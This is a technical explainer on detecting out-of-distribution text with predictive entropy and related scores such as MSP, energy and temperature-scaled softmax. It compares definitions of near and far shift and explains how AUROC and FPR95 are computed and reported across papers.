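# Detecting out-of-distribution text with predictive entropy, and why inputs close to the training data are harder to catch

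## What the detector has to decide, and what near and far mean

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data on which a machine-learning model was trained. Text classifiers, which sort messages by intent, reviews by sentiment or articles by subject, need it because they give every text a label from a fixed list, even if none fits. Predictive entropy, among the simplest signals used for detection, measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels. Engineers treat an even spread as a sign that the text may be out-of-distribution, but this sign is less reliable for texts that resemble the training data. Researchers mean at least two different things by that resemblance, and readers need to know which one applies to interpret the results correctly.

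### From text to label

Most of the classifiers in this research begin as a pretrained transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa, a neural network that has already learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of text. Developers add a small output layer and then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on labelled examples of their own task. These models are far smaller than the large language models behind chat assistants, which is part of their appeal. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that builds such classifiers automatically, and justifies using them by citing the cost and delay of running a large language model at scale or on a company's own machines.

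Suppose a classifier has been fine-tuned on newspaper articles labelled politics, business or sport. The software cuts each new article into tokens (words and pieces of words) and passes them through the network's layers. The last of these layers produces the feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers that is the network's internal representation of the whole text. For BERT-style models, *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) takes this vector from the position of a special marker at the start of the text. The output layer then combines the feature vector with one set of learned weights per class to give each of the three classes a raw score, called a logit.

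The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Every $p_k$ is positive, they add up to one, and the class with the largest becomes the label.

Suppose this classifier is given a recipe for lemon tart and produces logits of 1.2 for politics, 0.8 for business and 0.4 for sport (the numbers are invented). Softmax converts these to 47%, 32% and 21%, so the recipe is labelled politics. The classifier has no "none of these" option, so the three probabilities must add up to one even when no class fits. This is true even if all three logits are very low, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from each logit would leave the percentages unchanged.

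That recipe's probabilities are spread out enough to look suspicious. But a recipe with instructions to beat the eggs hard and finish inside twelve minutes might share enough vocabulary with match reports to get logits of 0.5, 0.3 and 4.0. Sport then has 95%, and the probabilities look normal. Fine-tuning taught the network what separates sport from politics and business, but gave it no reason to learn what separates sport from cooking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes the same point with images. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if the image contains features that distinguish cats from dogs.

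Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption that the texts a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Fixing this with a fourth label, "other", would require training examples of texts from outside that distribution, and Zhou and colleagues argue that developers usually don't know beforehand what those texts will look like.

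### A score, a threshold and a flag

In-distribution (ID) text comes from the same source and the same set of classes as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from a different source or belongs to none of the training classes. The simplest detectors leave the classifier unchanged and add a function $s(x)$ that gives each text $x$ a single number, the OOD score. An engineer picks a threshold $\gamma$, and the system flags the text if $s(x)$ is above $\gamma$. Otherwise it accepts the text and keeps the classifier's label. The direction of the score is a convention, and some researchers instead use a confidence score and flag texts below the threshold.

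What happens to flagged text depends on the application. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, consider a document-processing platform that passes flagged documents to a human reviewer. Zhou and colleagues also mention handing the text to a model built for another task. In either case, a lower threshold catches more recipes but also flags more ordinary political articles.

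Whether a text is OOD and whether the classifier labels it wrongly are separate questions, although the same score often has to be used for both. A news classifier may give similar probabilities to business and sport for an article about a football club's debts, even though the article is ID. Conversely, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews can correctly label an OOD text, such as a negative restaurant review.

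### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) separated these two questions in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The standard score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), also comes from that paper. It is the probability of the top class, and they treated a low value as a sign that an input might be misclassified or out-of-distribution. A softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, because the exponentials turn small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But out-of-distribution inputs tend to get a lower MSP than correctly classified in-distribution ones, so comparing MSP across inputs can be informative even when the value itself is misleading. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel report that a relative of entropy, the distance of the whole softmax distribution from a uniform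 one, behaved much like MSP.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection" and with making the subject easier to study, because they built their tests from existing public datasets when many earlier ones were proprietary or of low quality. Later work still uses their baseline, MSP. Baran and colleagues compare seven newer methods with it, and Arshinov and colleagues' library uses it as the detector for classifiers trained on a few examples per class. Li and colleagues think the whole approach is misconceived, but they still call MSP and similar simple methods highly competitive.

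### What can change in a text

"Different from the training data" covers several situations, and detectors do not respond to them alike. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two parts. Semantic features $\phi_s$ help to decide the label. In a film review they are the words of praise and complaint. Background features $\phi_b$, such as genre or style, do not help to decide it. Formally, for every label $y$,

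$$p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s),$$

so knowing the label tells one nothing about the background features and something about the semantic ones.

A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_s$, typically because new classes appear. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers. None of its labels fits, so any label it gives is wrong. A background shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_b$. Their example is a sentiment classifier that was trained on IMDB film reviews and now gets book reviews from GoodReads. "Movie" has become "book", but "best" and "beautifully" are still praise. Positive and negative are still the right labels, and the classifier may well choose correctly.

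Arora and colleagues acknowledge that real changes mix the two kinds of shift, so they classify each pair of datasets by whichever shift seems more prominent. For example, SNLI and RTE are both collections of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other. Arora and colleagues count the move from SNLI to RTE as a background shift, although SNLI has three labels and RTE only two.

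Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a background shift. For their purposes, Zhou and colleagues count a text as OOD only if its true label is not among the training labels. They allow the model to accept a text from a new source if its label is among them, because the model can still classify it correctly. Arora and colleagues want to guard against every kind of shift, and they argue that a system should abstain more readily in fields like healthcare, where a wrong prediction does more harm.

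The disagreement is partly about what the flag is for. The narrower definition suits a flag meant to keep impossible labels out of a database. But a flag meant to alert a maintainer that the incoming text has changed, perhaps before accuracy starts to drop, should catch the GoodReads reviews. The two definitions classify some datasets differently. In one, annotators changed IMDB reviews as little as they could to make positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. Arora and colleagues and Kim and colleagues treat the edited reviews as a semantic shift because the words that decide the label have changed. But each edited review is still positive or negative, so it isn't OOD under Zhou and colleagues' rule.

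Task shift occurs when a system receives text meant for a different task, such as when a topic classifier receives sentence pairs from an entailment test. Arora and colleagues leave it out, arguing that users usually know what a system is for. That is reasonable for someone who opens a sentiment tool to score reviews, but less convincing for an automatic pipeline that forwards whatever arrives. Baran and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system may receive inputs that depart from its trained task. Zhou and colleagues include such inputs as a form of semantic shift, since no training label fits them either.

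### Two meanings of near

Researchers also call OOD text near-OOD if it resembles the training data and far-OOD if it does not. But groups define resemblance differently, some by the source of the text and others by the task.

For Baran and colleagues, near text mostly means new classes from the same source. They start from about 210,000 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2022, merge the 42 subject classes into 17, train on the seven most common and hold back the other ten. The held-back headlines share the site, style and length of the training headlines, but none of the seven training labels is correct for them. Reviews of films, hotels and restaurants serve as far-OOD text. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, also define near as the same domain with different classes. They use requests to a banking assistant, training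 on half of the request types and holding back the rest. A model trained on requests like "I would like to make a transfer" should then flag "What is in my bank accounts?"

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) use "near" differently in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for measuring the uncertainty of neural networks. They fine-tune BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Near-OOD text comes from sentiment analysis outside film reviews, and far-OOD text comes from a different task. In this set-up, the correct label for every near-OOD text is one of the two the classifier was trained to predict.

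These problems are nearly opposite. The held-back headline has a familiar background but belongs to a class the classifier wasn't trained on, whereas the restaurant review belongs to a familiar class but has a new background. A detector could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

Papers often mix two kinds of test, one using classes held back from training and the other using text from a different source. Lafage and colleagues follow two recent protocols that treat the second kind differently. Liu and colleagues, when they train on SST-2, don't count IMDB reviews as OOD, because both datasets are sentiment tasks. Kim and colleagues apply the term to both held-back news classes and Yelp business reviews paired with SST-2. Baran and colleagues put both kinds in a single near group, which contains held-back headlines and tweets on similar topics with very different sentence structure.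 The original baseline paper also contains both tests, though it doesn't use the near and far vocabulary. In it, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a newsgroup collection and used the other five as OOD text. They also tested a classifier of IMDB reviews on product reviews and snippets by professional critics.

People usually decide which text counts as near by looking at it. Baran and colleagues define similarity in a "human-intuitive way", based on the theme of the text, the task and whether the sentences are well formed. Following them, Arshinov and colleagues use four grades. Close-OOD text comes from held-back classes under the same broad heading as a training class, and mid-OOD text comes from held-back classes under other headings in the same dataset. Far-OOD text comes from another dataset with a different domain, and very-far-OOD text is random letters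 arranged to look like words. The split between close and mid matters because texts from the same dataset can be about different subjects.

*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) is an exception. It adopts a measure from Winkens and colleagues. Several classifiers assign each out-of-distribution input a probability of belonging to each known class, and the measure is the logarithm of the average of these probabilities over classifiers and inputs. A cut-off separates near pairs of datasets from far ones, though some pairs fall on both sides of it because the measure varies from class to class. This removes human judgment from the grading. But if near inputs are by definition the ones that classifiers confuse with known classes, it is unsurprising that classifiers have trouble with them.

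Distance also depends on the training classes as much as on the incoming text. The classifier from the start of this section learned politics, business and sport, so a recipe from the same newspaper is close to its training data in source but hardly in subject. If the classifier had also learned health and travel, the recipe would be closer in subject. If it had learned food, the recipe would be ID. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) uses this dependence to make a harder and an easier test from one dataset. It prompts a language model to hold back classes that closely match some of the remaining ones for the harder test, and classes as unlike the remaining ones as possible for the easier test. The term "near-OOD" therefore doesn't identify a test by itself, so a study also has to state which classes the classifier learned and whether the foreign texts bring new classes or the old classes in a new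 domain.

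## Computing predictive entropy and the scores related to it

The simplest OOD scores use logits that the classifier has already computed, so they add almost no computation. They differ in how many logits they use and whether they use them before or after the softmax. These differences can change which texts a system flags, though less often than you might expect from the number of formulas.

### The formulas

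Take a classifier with $K$ classes, logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and softmax probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Its predictive entropy for a text $x$ is

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity $-\log p_k$ is large for an improbable label, and entropy averages it over all the labels in proportion to their probabilities. The result is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all the classes share it equally. A high value suggests OOD text.

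Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't change the ranking of texts, but a threshold chosen in nats will be wrong for scores in bits.

The maximum entropy, $\log K$, grows with the number of classes $K$, from 1.10 nats for three classes to 5.01 for 150. An entropy of 1 nat is therefore 91% of the maximum with three classes and 20% with 150. Dividing by $\log K$ puts both classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1, so we can compare how close their outputs are to uniform, but a threshold set for one classifier still can't be reused for the other. If the probability is split evenly between two labels, the entropy is 0.69 nats for either classifier, which is 63% of the maximum with three classes and 14% with 150. Another option is $e^{H}$, which can be read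 as the effective number of labels and equals 2 in both cases.

Some papers use the distance from a uniform distribution instead. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) uses the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform, which equals $H(x) - \log K$ and so ranks texts exactly as entropy does. A variant tested in the paper replaces the uniform distribution with the share of each class in the training data, so a text scores highest when its predicted class probabilities match those shares. According to the paper, this should help when some classes are much more common than others.

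The maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, ranges from $1/K$ to 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel treat OOD inputs as the group to detect, they negate MSP so that a high score suggests an OOD input, as with entropy.

Two further scores skip the softmax:

$$\text{MaxLogit}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

$E$ is the energy score, which *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) credits to a 2020 paper by Weitang Liu and colleagues. A low maximum logit or a high energy suggests OOD text. Neither score has a fixed range. The log of the summed exponentials lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\log K$, so energy is roughly the negative of the maximum logit, especially when one class dominates.

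Energy and entropy are also related. Since $\log p_k = z_k + E(x)$, entropy can be rewritten as

$$H(x) = -E(x) - \sum_k p_k z_k.$$

A constant added to every logit cancels out of this expression, although it changes $E$.

Papers sometimes get the sign of a score wrong, so it helps to check it before setting a threshold. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) associates high energy with OOD images, but its formula for the energy score lacks a minus sign, so a high value indicates an in-distribution image. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) calls its score the negative entropy but prints the formula for ordinary entropy. Scoring a few texts that are clearly OOD will show whether a given implementation assigns them high or low values.

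### Three texts, scored five ways

Suppose the newspaper classifier from the previous section, whose labels are sport, business and politics in that order, receives three texts. The first is a typical match report. The second, an article from the same newspaper's health pages about knee injuries in runners, is near-OOD because it belongs to a new class. The third, a recipe from a cookery site, is far-OOD. The logits below are invented.

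| | Match report (ID) | Knee injuries (near-OOD) | Recipe (far-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (6, 1, 0) | (5, 1, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| MSP | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.506 |
| Entropy, nats | 0.057 | 0.129 | 1.020 |
| Entropy, bits | 0.083 | 0.186 | 1.472 |
| Entropy divided by log 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Energy | −6.01 | −5.02 | −1.68 |

For the match report, the exponentials of the logits are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, which contribute 0.009, 0.033 and 0.015 nats to the entropy. More than half of the entropy comes from the second label, which has less than 1% of the probability.

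Every score in the table ranks the three texts in the same order. The recipe is easy to catch, since an entropy threshold of 0.5 nats would flag it and accept the other two. To flag the health article as well, an engineer would have to set the threshold below 0.129, which would also flag many legitimate articles. For example, a report on a football club's debts that gets 60% for sport and 40% for business has an entropy of 0.67.

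The health article and the match report differ by 1 in energy and by 0.07 in entropy, but these gaps aren't comparable because any score can be rescaled. The better score is the one that more often ranks OOD texts above ID texts, and the table has only one text of each kind, which is too few to measure this.

The recipe's small logits are realistic, at least by analogy with images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that unfamiliar images tend to produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude, apparently because they lack the patterns the network learned to extract. The smaller magnitude shrinks the differences between the logits, which flattens the probabilities.

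### Two labels, and more than two

With two labels, entropy and MSP are interchangeable. If the top label has probability $p$, the other has $1-p$, and the entropy is

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so the text with the lower MSP always has the higher entropy. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC, the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. Each threshold on one score also has an equivalent on the other. For example, flagging texts with an MSP below 0.9 is the same as flagging those with an entropy above 0.325 nats. A sentiment classifier with only positive and negative labels therefore needs only one of the two scores.

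With three or more labels, the top probability no longer determines the rest. The distributions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats, so only entropy gives the second a higher OOD score. The first resembles the example of the football club's debts, where the probability is split between two labels and the third is ruled out. In the second, the remaining probability is spread over all the other labels, which is arguably more typical of a text that fits no label.

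Another common score, the softmax gap, is the difference between the two largest probabilities, and a small gap indicates uncertainty. The gap is 0.2 for the first distribution and 0.4 for the second, so the first looks more suspicious, the opposite of the order entropy gives. The gap's order makes more sense for finding texts the classifier may have mislabelled than for finding out-of-distribution texts.

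Rényi entropy, one of several alternatives listed by *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), connects entropy and MSP. It has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the collision entropy, $-\log\sum_k p_k^2$, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes $-\log \text{MSP}$. Raising $\alpha$ gives the less probable labels less influence. The two distributions above differ by 0.28 nats in ordinary entropy, by 0.17 in collision entropy and not at all in MSP.

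GEN, a generalised entropy score from 2023, instead gives small probabilities more influence than ordinary entropy does. It adds up $p_k^{\gamma}(1-p_k)^{\gamma}$ over the most probable classes, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes about 0.50, and a class with a probability of 0.01 contributes about 0.63. Their contributions to ordinary entropy are 0.007 and 0.046. GEN is therefore sensitive to small differences among the unlikely labels even when the top probability is close to 1.

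*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces leaderboard results for GEN on image classifiers with 100, 200 and 1,000 classes. Compared with MSP, GEN raised AUROC by 0.3 to 1.0 points on near-OOD images, which are harder to catch, and by 1.2 to 4.5 points on far-OOD images.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

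$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Engineers often use it to correct overconfidence, choosing $T$ on held-out ID texts so that labels with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't affect detection because it leaves the ranking of texts unchanged under both MSP and entropy. The top probability is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two logits, and it increases with $d$ at every temperature.

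With three labels, changing the temperature can change the ranking. For example, if one text has logits (10, 8, 0) and another has (3, 0, 0), their MSPs at $T=1$ are 0.88 and 0.91, so the first is more suspicious. At $T=10$ they are 0.46 and 0.40, so the second is more suspicious. At a low temperature MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, whereas at a high temperature it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits. The order does not always change. At $T=10$ the match report, the health article and the recipe have entropies of 1.06, 1.07 and 1.10 nats, in the same order as before, but the old threshold of 0.5 would now flag all of them.

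A high temperature can also solve a numerical problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 17, so all texts beyond that point get the same MSP score. Pearce and colleagues call this saturation and correct it by computing entropy at $T=10$. The correction made no difference for the five image classifiers they trained from scratch. For five pretrained classifiers they fine-tuned, it raised AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

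In *COOkeD*'s leaderboard results, temperature scaling improves MSP slightly more, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, again with image classifiers. For text, the nearest evidence is from ODIN, which combines a temperature with a small, calculated nudge to the input. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (2019) tests ODIN on requests to voice assistants, using convolutional networks, an older and smaller type of model than BERT. One network sorted English requests into 150 intents, and another sorted Chinese requests into 67 domains. Because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, the nudge was applied to the network's last feature layer instead.

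ODIN raised MSP's AUROC from 92.9% to 95.1% on English requests that the assistant didn't support, and from 88.4% to 90.2% on Chinese chit-chat and nonsense. On Chinese requests with held-back intents, which resembled the training requests, AUROC rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. The test doesn't separate the effect of the temperature from that of the nudge.

### What the softmax discards

The logits (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) differ by a constant of 8, so they produce identical probabilities. Both have an MSP of 0.9999 and an entropy of 0.001 nats, but their maximum logits are 10 and 2, and their energies are −10 and −2. If the first is typical of ID texts, maximum logit and energy can flag the second, while no score based only on the probabilities can distinguish the two.

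It is less clear how often real classifiers produce such pairs. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly favor any overall level of the logits. Pearce and colleagues also examined the output layers of trained image classifiers and found small bias terms and class weight vectors of similar length, pointing in almost evenly spread directions. If that pattern held exactly, the weight vectors would cancel out and the logits for every input would sum to zero. Neither (10, 0, 0) nor (2, −8, −8) could occur, and the logits could be reconstructed from the probabilities. Energy would still combine the probabilities differently, but it would add no information. Real networks only approximate the pattern, particularly when they have many related classes, so energy may still contain some extra information.

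Energy and MSP also respond in opposite ways when the logits of the runner-up labels rise. The logits (4, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 3) have the same maximum, but MSP falls from 0.96 for the first to 0.58 for the second, which makes the second look more like OOD text. Energy also falls, from −4.04 to −4.55, but lower energy is a sign of ID text, so the second looks more like ID text under that score.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes this opposition and finds that the better choice depends on the network. It discusses three image classifiers. MSP's treatment of the other logits suited a ResNet-50d, energy's suited a MobileNetV3, and the top logit alone worked best for a Swin Transformer. An engineer therefore can't tell from the formulas which score will work better for a new classifier. The limited evidence from text gives no reason to prefer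 energy by default. In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026), energy did worse than MSP and maximum logit at detecting unfamiliar scientific abstracts with BERT and GPT-2 classifiers.

None of these scores can distinguish an OOD input from an ID input when both produce the same confident logits, a limitation that *CORE* (2026) describes for images.

### Entropy against MSP in experiments

Most direct comparisons of entropy with MSP use image classifiers. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using six training losses. They tested each network on similar photographs of new classes (near-OOD) and on photographs of house numbers (far-OOD). Entropy had a higher AUROC than MSP in all twelve comparisons, by at most 0.54 points. Macêdo et al. and Pearce et al. also tested image classifiers, some with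 ten classes and some with 100. For text, *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* scored the same intent and domain classifiers with both entropy and MSP and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Source | Classifier | OOD inputs | Entropy's AUROC minus MSP's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Images, 10 classes | New classes, similar photographs | 0.15 to 0.24 |
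| Zhan and colleagues | Images, 10 classes | House numbers | 0.24 to 0.54 |
| Macêdo and colleagues | Images, 10 classes | Other image datasets | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Macêdo and colleagues | Images, 100 classes | Other image datasets | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Images, 10 classes | Other image datasets | 0 to 1.3 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Images, 100 classes | Other image datasets | 2.0 |
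| *Out-of-domain Detection* | English requests, 150 classes | Unsupported requests | −0.04 |
| *Out-of-domain Detection* | Chinese requests, 67 classes | Held-back intents | 0.21 |
| *Out-of-domain Detection* | Chinese requests, 67 classes | Chit-chat and nonsense | 0.61 |

In the image experiments, entropy helps more with 100 classes than with ten. This fits the algebra, since the probabilities that MSP leaves out contain more information when there are more classes. But on the English requests, entropy didn't help even with 150 classes.

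Entropy also tends to help more on distant inputs. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues scored the averaged probabilities of three image classifiers, they also found that entropy did better than MSP on far-OOD images. But the pattern is not uniform. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) grades OOD images into 11 levels of difficulty for each network, and the median network did better with entropy at every level except 7, 8 and 9.

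Two scores with nearly identical AUROCs can still perform differently at a particular threshold. On the English requests, the dialogue paper reports an FPR95 of 39.7% for MSP and 31.9% for entropy. FPR95 is the error rate on one group when the threshold correctly recognises 95% of the other, so this would be a substantial improvement. However, for held-back Chinese intents, the paper reports a lower false-positive rate for MSP at 95% recognition than at 90%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same ranking. The AUROC figures are therefore safer evidence than the false-positive rates.

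Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) compared uncertainty scores on text more broadly in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. They trained several kinds of model, including fine-tuned BERTs, on English voice commands, Danish named-entity recognition and Finnish part-of-speech tagging, then tested whether each score separated ID from OOD text. For the Danish and Finnish tasks, which require a prediction for every word, they averaged the scores over each sentence. Besides entropy, MSP and the softmax gap, they included the Dempster–Shafer score, $K/(K+\sum_k e^{z_k})$, and scores that need several predictions for each text, such as mutual information.

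The Dempster–Shafer score rises whenever energy rises, so for a given classifier the two rank texts identically. The comparison's results for the Dempster–Shafer score therefore also apply to energy, at least for the English commands, where each text gets a single prediction. Ulmer and colleagues found that no score was best throughout, and that different scores for the same model often performed similarly.

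Changing the training method may matter more than changing the formula. Macêdo and colleagues argue that entropy gains little over MSP because ordinary training puts almost all the probability on one class, leaving little variation among the other classes for entropy to measure. They replaced the usual logits with distances from a learned prototype for each class, multiplied those distances by ten during training, and removed the multiplier afterwards. This made the probabilities much flatter, and entropy separated ID from OOD inputs far better in their image experiments.

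They also tested this on text, using a classifier of newsgroup posts and three out-of-distribution sources. AUROC rose from 85.4% to 90.0% on film reviews, from 82.5% to 88.2% on Yelp reviews, and from 80.9% to 82.7% on image captions. These gains can't be attributed to entropy alone, because the baseline used ordinary training with MSP and the new system changed both the training and the score.

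## Building the test and measuring separation with AUROC

The scores in the previous section often differed by less than a point of AUROC, but the design of the test can change AUROC by ten points or more. To compare two results, we need to know how the researchers chose their texts, trained their classifiers and counted errors.

### From training run to result

A test starts with a classifier trained only on ID texts. Baran and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 66,223 headlines from their seven HuffPost classes and used another 26,475 to decide when to stop training. A further 39,688 headlines from the same classes were kept out of training and formed the ID side of the test. A classifier is usually more confident about texts it has trained on, so reusing the training headlines would make the ID entropies unusually low, and the OOD texts would stand out more than they would in real use.

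The experimenter then chooses at least one near and one far OOD set, runs the classifier on all the texts, and scores each text with the chosen formula. No threshold is needed yet. AUROC compares the ID scores with those of one OOD set at a time, so a study with two near sets and three far sets produces five values. The near and far values should go in separate columns.

Fine-tuning also involves randomness, such as in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different entropies for the same text. Baran and colleagues repeated the process, including fine-tuning, five times with different random seeds and reported a mean and standard deviation for each set.

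### AUROC by hand

Suppose a classifier gives four held-out ID texts entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 nats. It also scores four far-OOD and four near-OOD texts, with the invented results below. For each OOD set, we compare every OOD text with every ID text, which makes 16 comparisons. AUROC is the share of comparisons in which the OOD text has the higher entropy, with a tie counting as half.

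| OOD set | Entropies | Number of ID texts with lower entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 1.00 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 15/16 = 94% |
| Near | 0.08, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10/16 = 62.5% |

The same number is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives AUROC its name. The curve plots the share of OOD texts above a threshold against the share of ID texts above it, as the threshold drops from the top of the scale. For the near set, the curve goes up by a quarter as the threshold passes 0.80, right by a quarter as it passes 0.60, up again at 0.40, and so on. The area under it consists of four strips, each a quarter wide, with heights of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.625.

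Random scores give an AUROC of about 50%, and a lower value means that the score tends to rank in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in the wrong order. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT to sort questions into 50 types and then tested it on image captions. MSP had an AUROC of 32.3%, so the classifier was usually more confident about a caption than about a question.

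To relate AUROC to the distance between the two groups, suppose that ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let $d$ be the gap between their means, measured in standard deviations. If we subtract a random ID score from a random OOD score, the difference is also normal, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ (because the variances add). AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

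$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A gap of half a standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.64, and a gap of two gives 0.92.

Real entropies are not normally distributed, since ID texts' entropies tend to cluster near zero. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the formula still holds if the same order-preserving transformation would make both groups normal with equal spread.

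### FPR95 and its two conventions

AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, including many that no engineer would use. FPR95 is the error rate at the single threshold that correctly recognises 95% of one group, and the choice of group varies between papers.

Baran and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID texts, and FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that it also accepts. (They don't say outright that ID is the positive class, but their scores measure confidence that a text is ID.) In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues instead set the threshold to flag 95% of the OOD texts. They call the share of ID texts flagged by mistake FAR95, for false alarm rate. In *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2023) use the same name for the share of OOD texts accepted as ID. Hu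 and Khan count false alarms as Arora and colleagues do, but with a threshold that flags 90% of the OOD texts.

In the equal-variance normal model, the choice makes no difference. Both conventions give $\Phi(1.645 - d)$:

| Gap $d$ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 87% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% |

At an AUROC of 92%, a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts would also flag more than a third of the ordinary ones. The model's predictions are reasonably close to at least some real results. For MSP, Baran and colleagues report an AUROC of 74.2% on the held-back headlines, from which the model predicts an FPR95 of 77%. They measured 82.3%. For IMDB reviews, the model predicts 17%, and they measured 19.6%.

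The two conventions can also give very different error rates for the same detector. Suppose that 90% of OOD texts have higher entropy than every ID text, and the other 10% have lower entropy than every ID text. AUROC is then 90%. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts lets through only the low-entropy 10% of OOD texts, so FPR95 is 10% by Baran and colleagues' convention. Flagging 95% of OOD texts requires a threshold so low that it also flags every ID text, which makes the error rate 100% by Arora and colleagues' convention.

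Published error rates are easy to misread because they can count different mistakes. Baran et al. and Arora et al. each trained a classifier on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and tested MSP on IMDB reviews. Baran et al. report an error of 77.7%, which is the share of IMDB reviews that MSP failed to flag. Arora et al. report 76.5%, which is the share of SST-2 sentences that it wrongly flagged. The AUROCs from the same two experiments are 83.2% and 66.2%, respectively.

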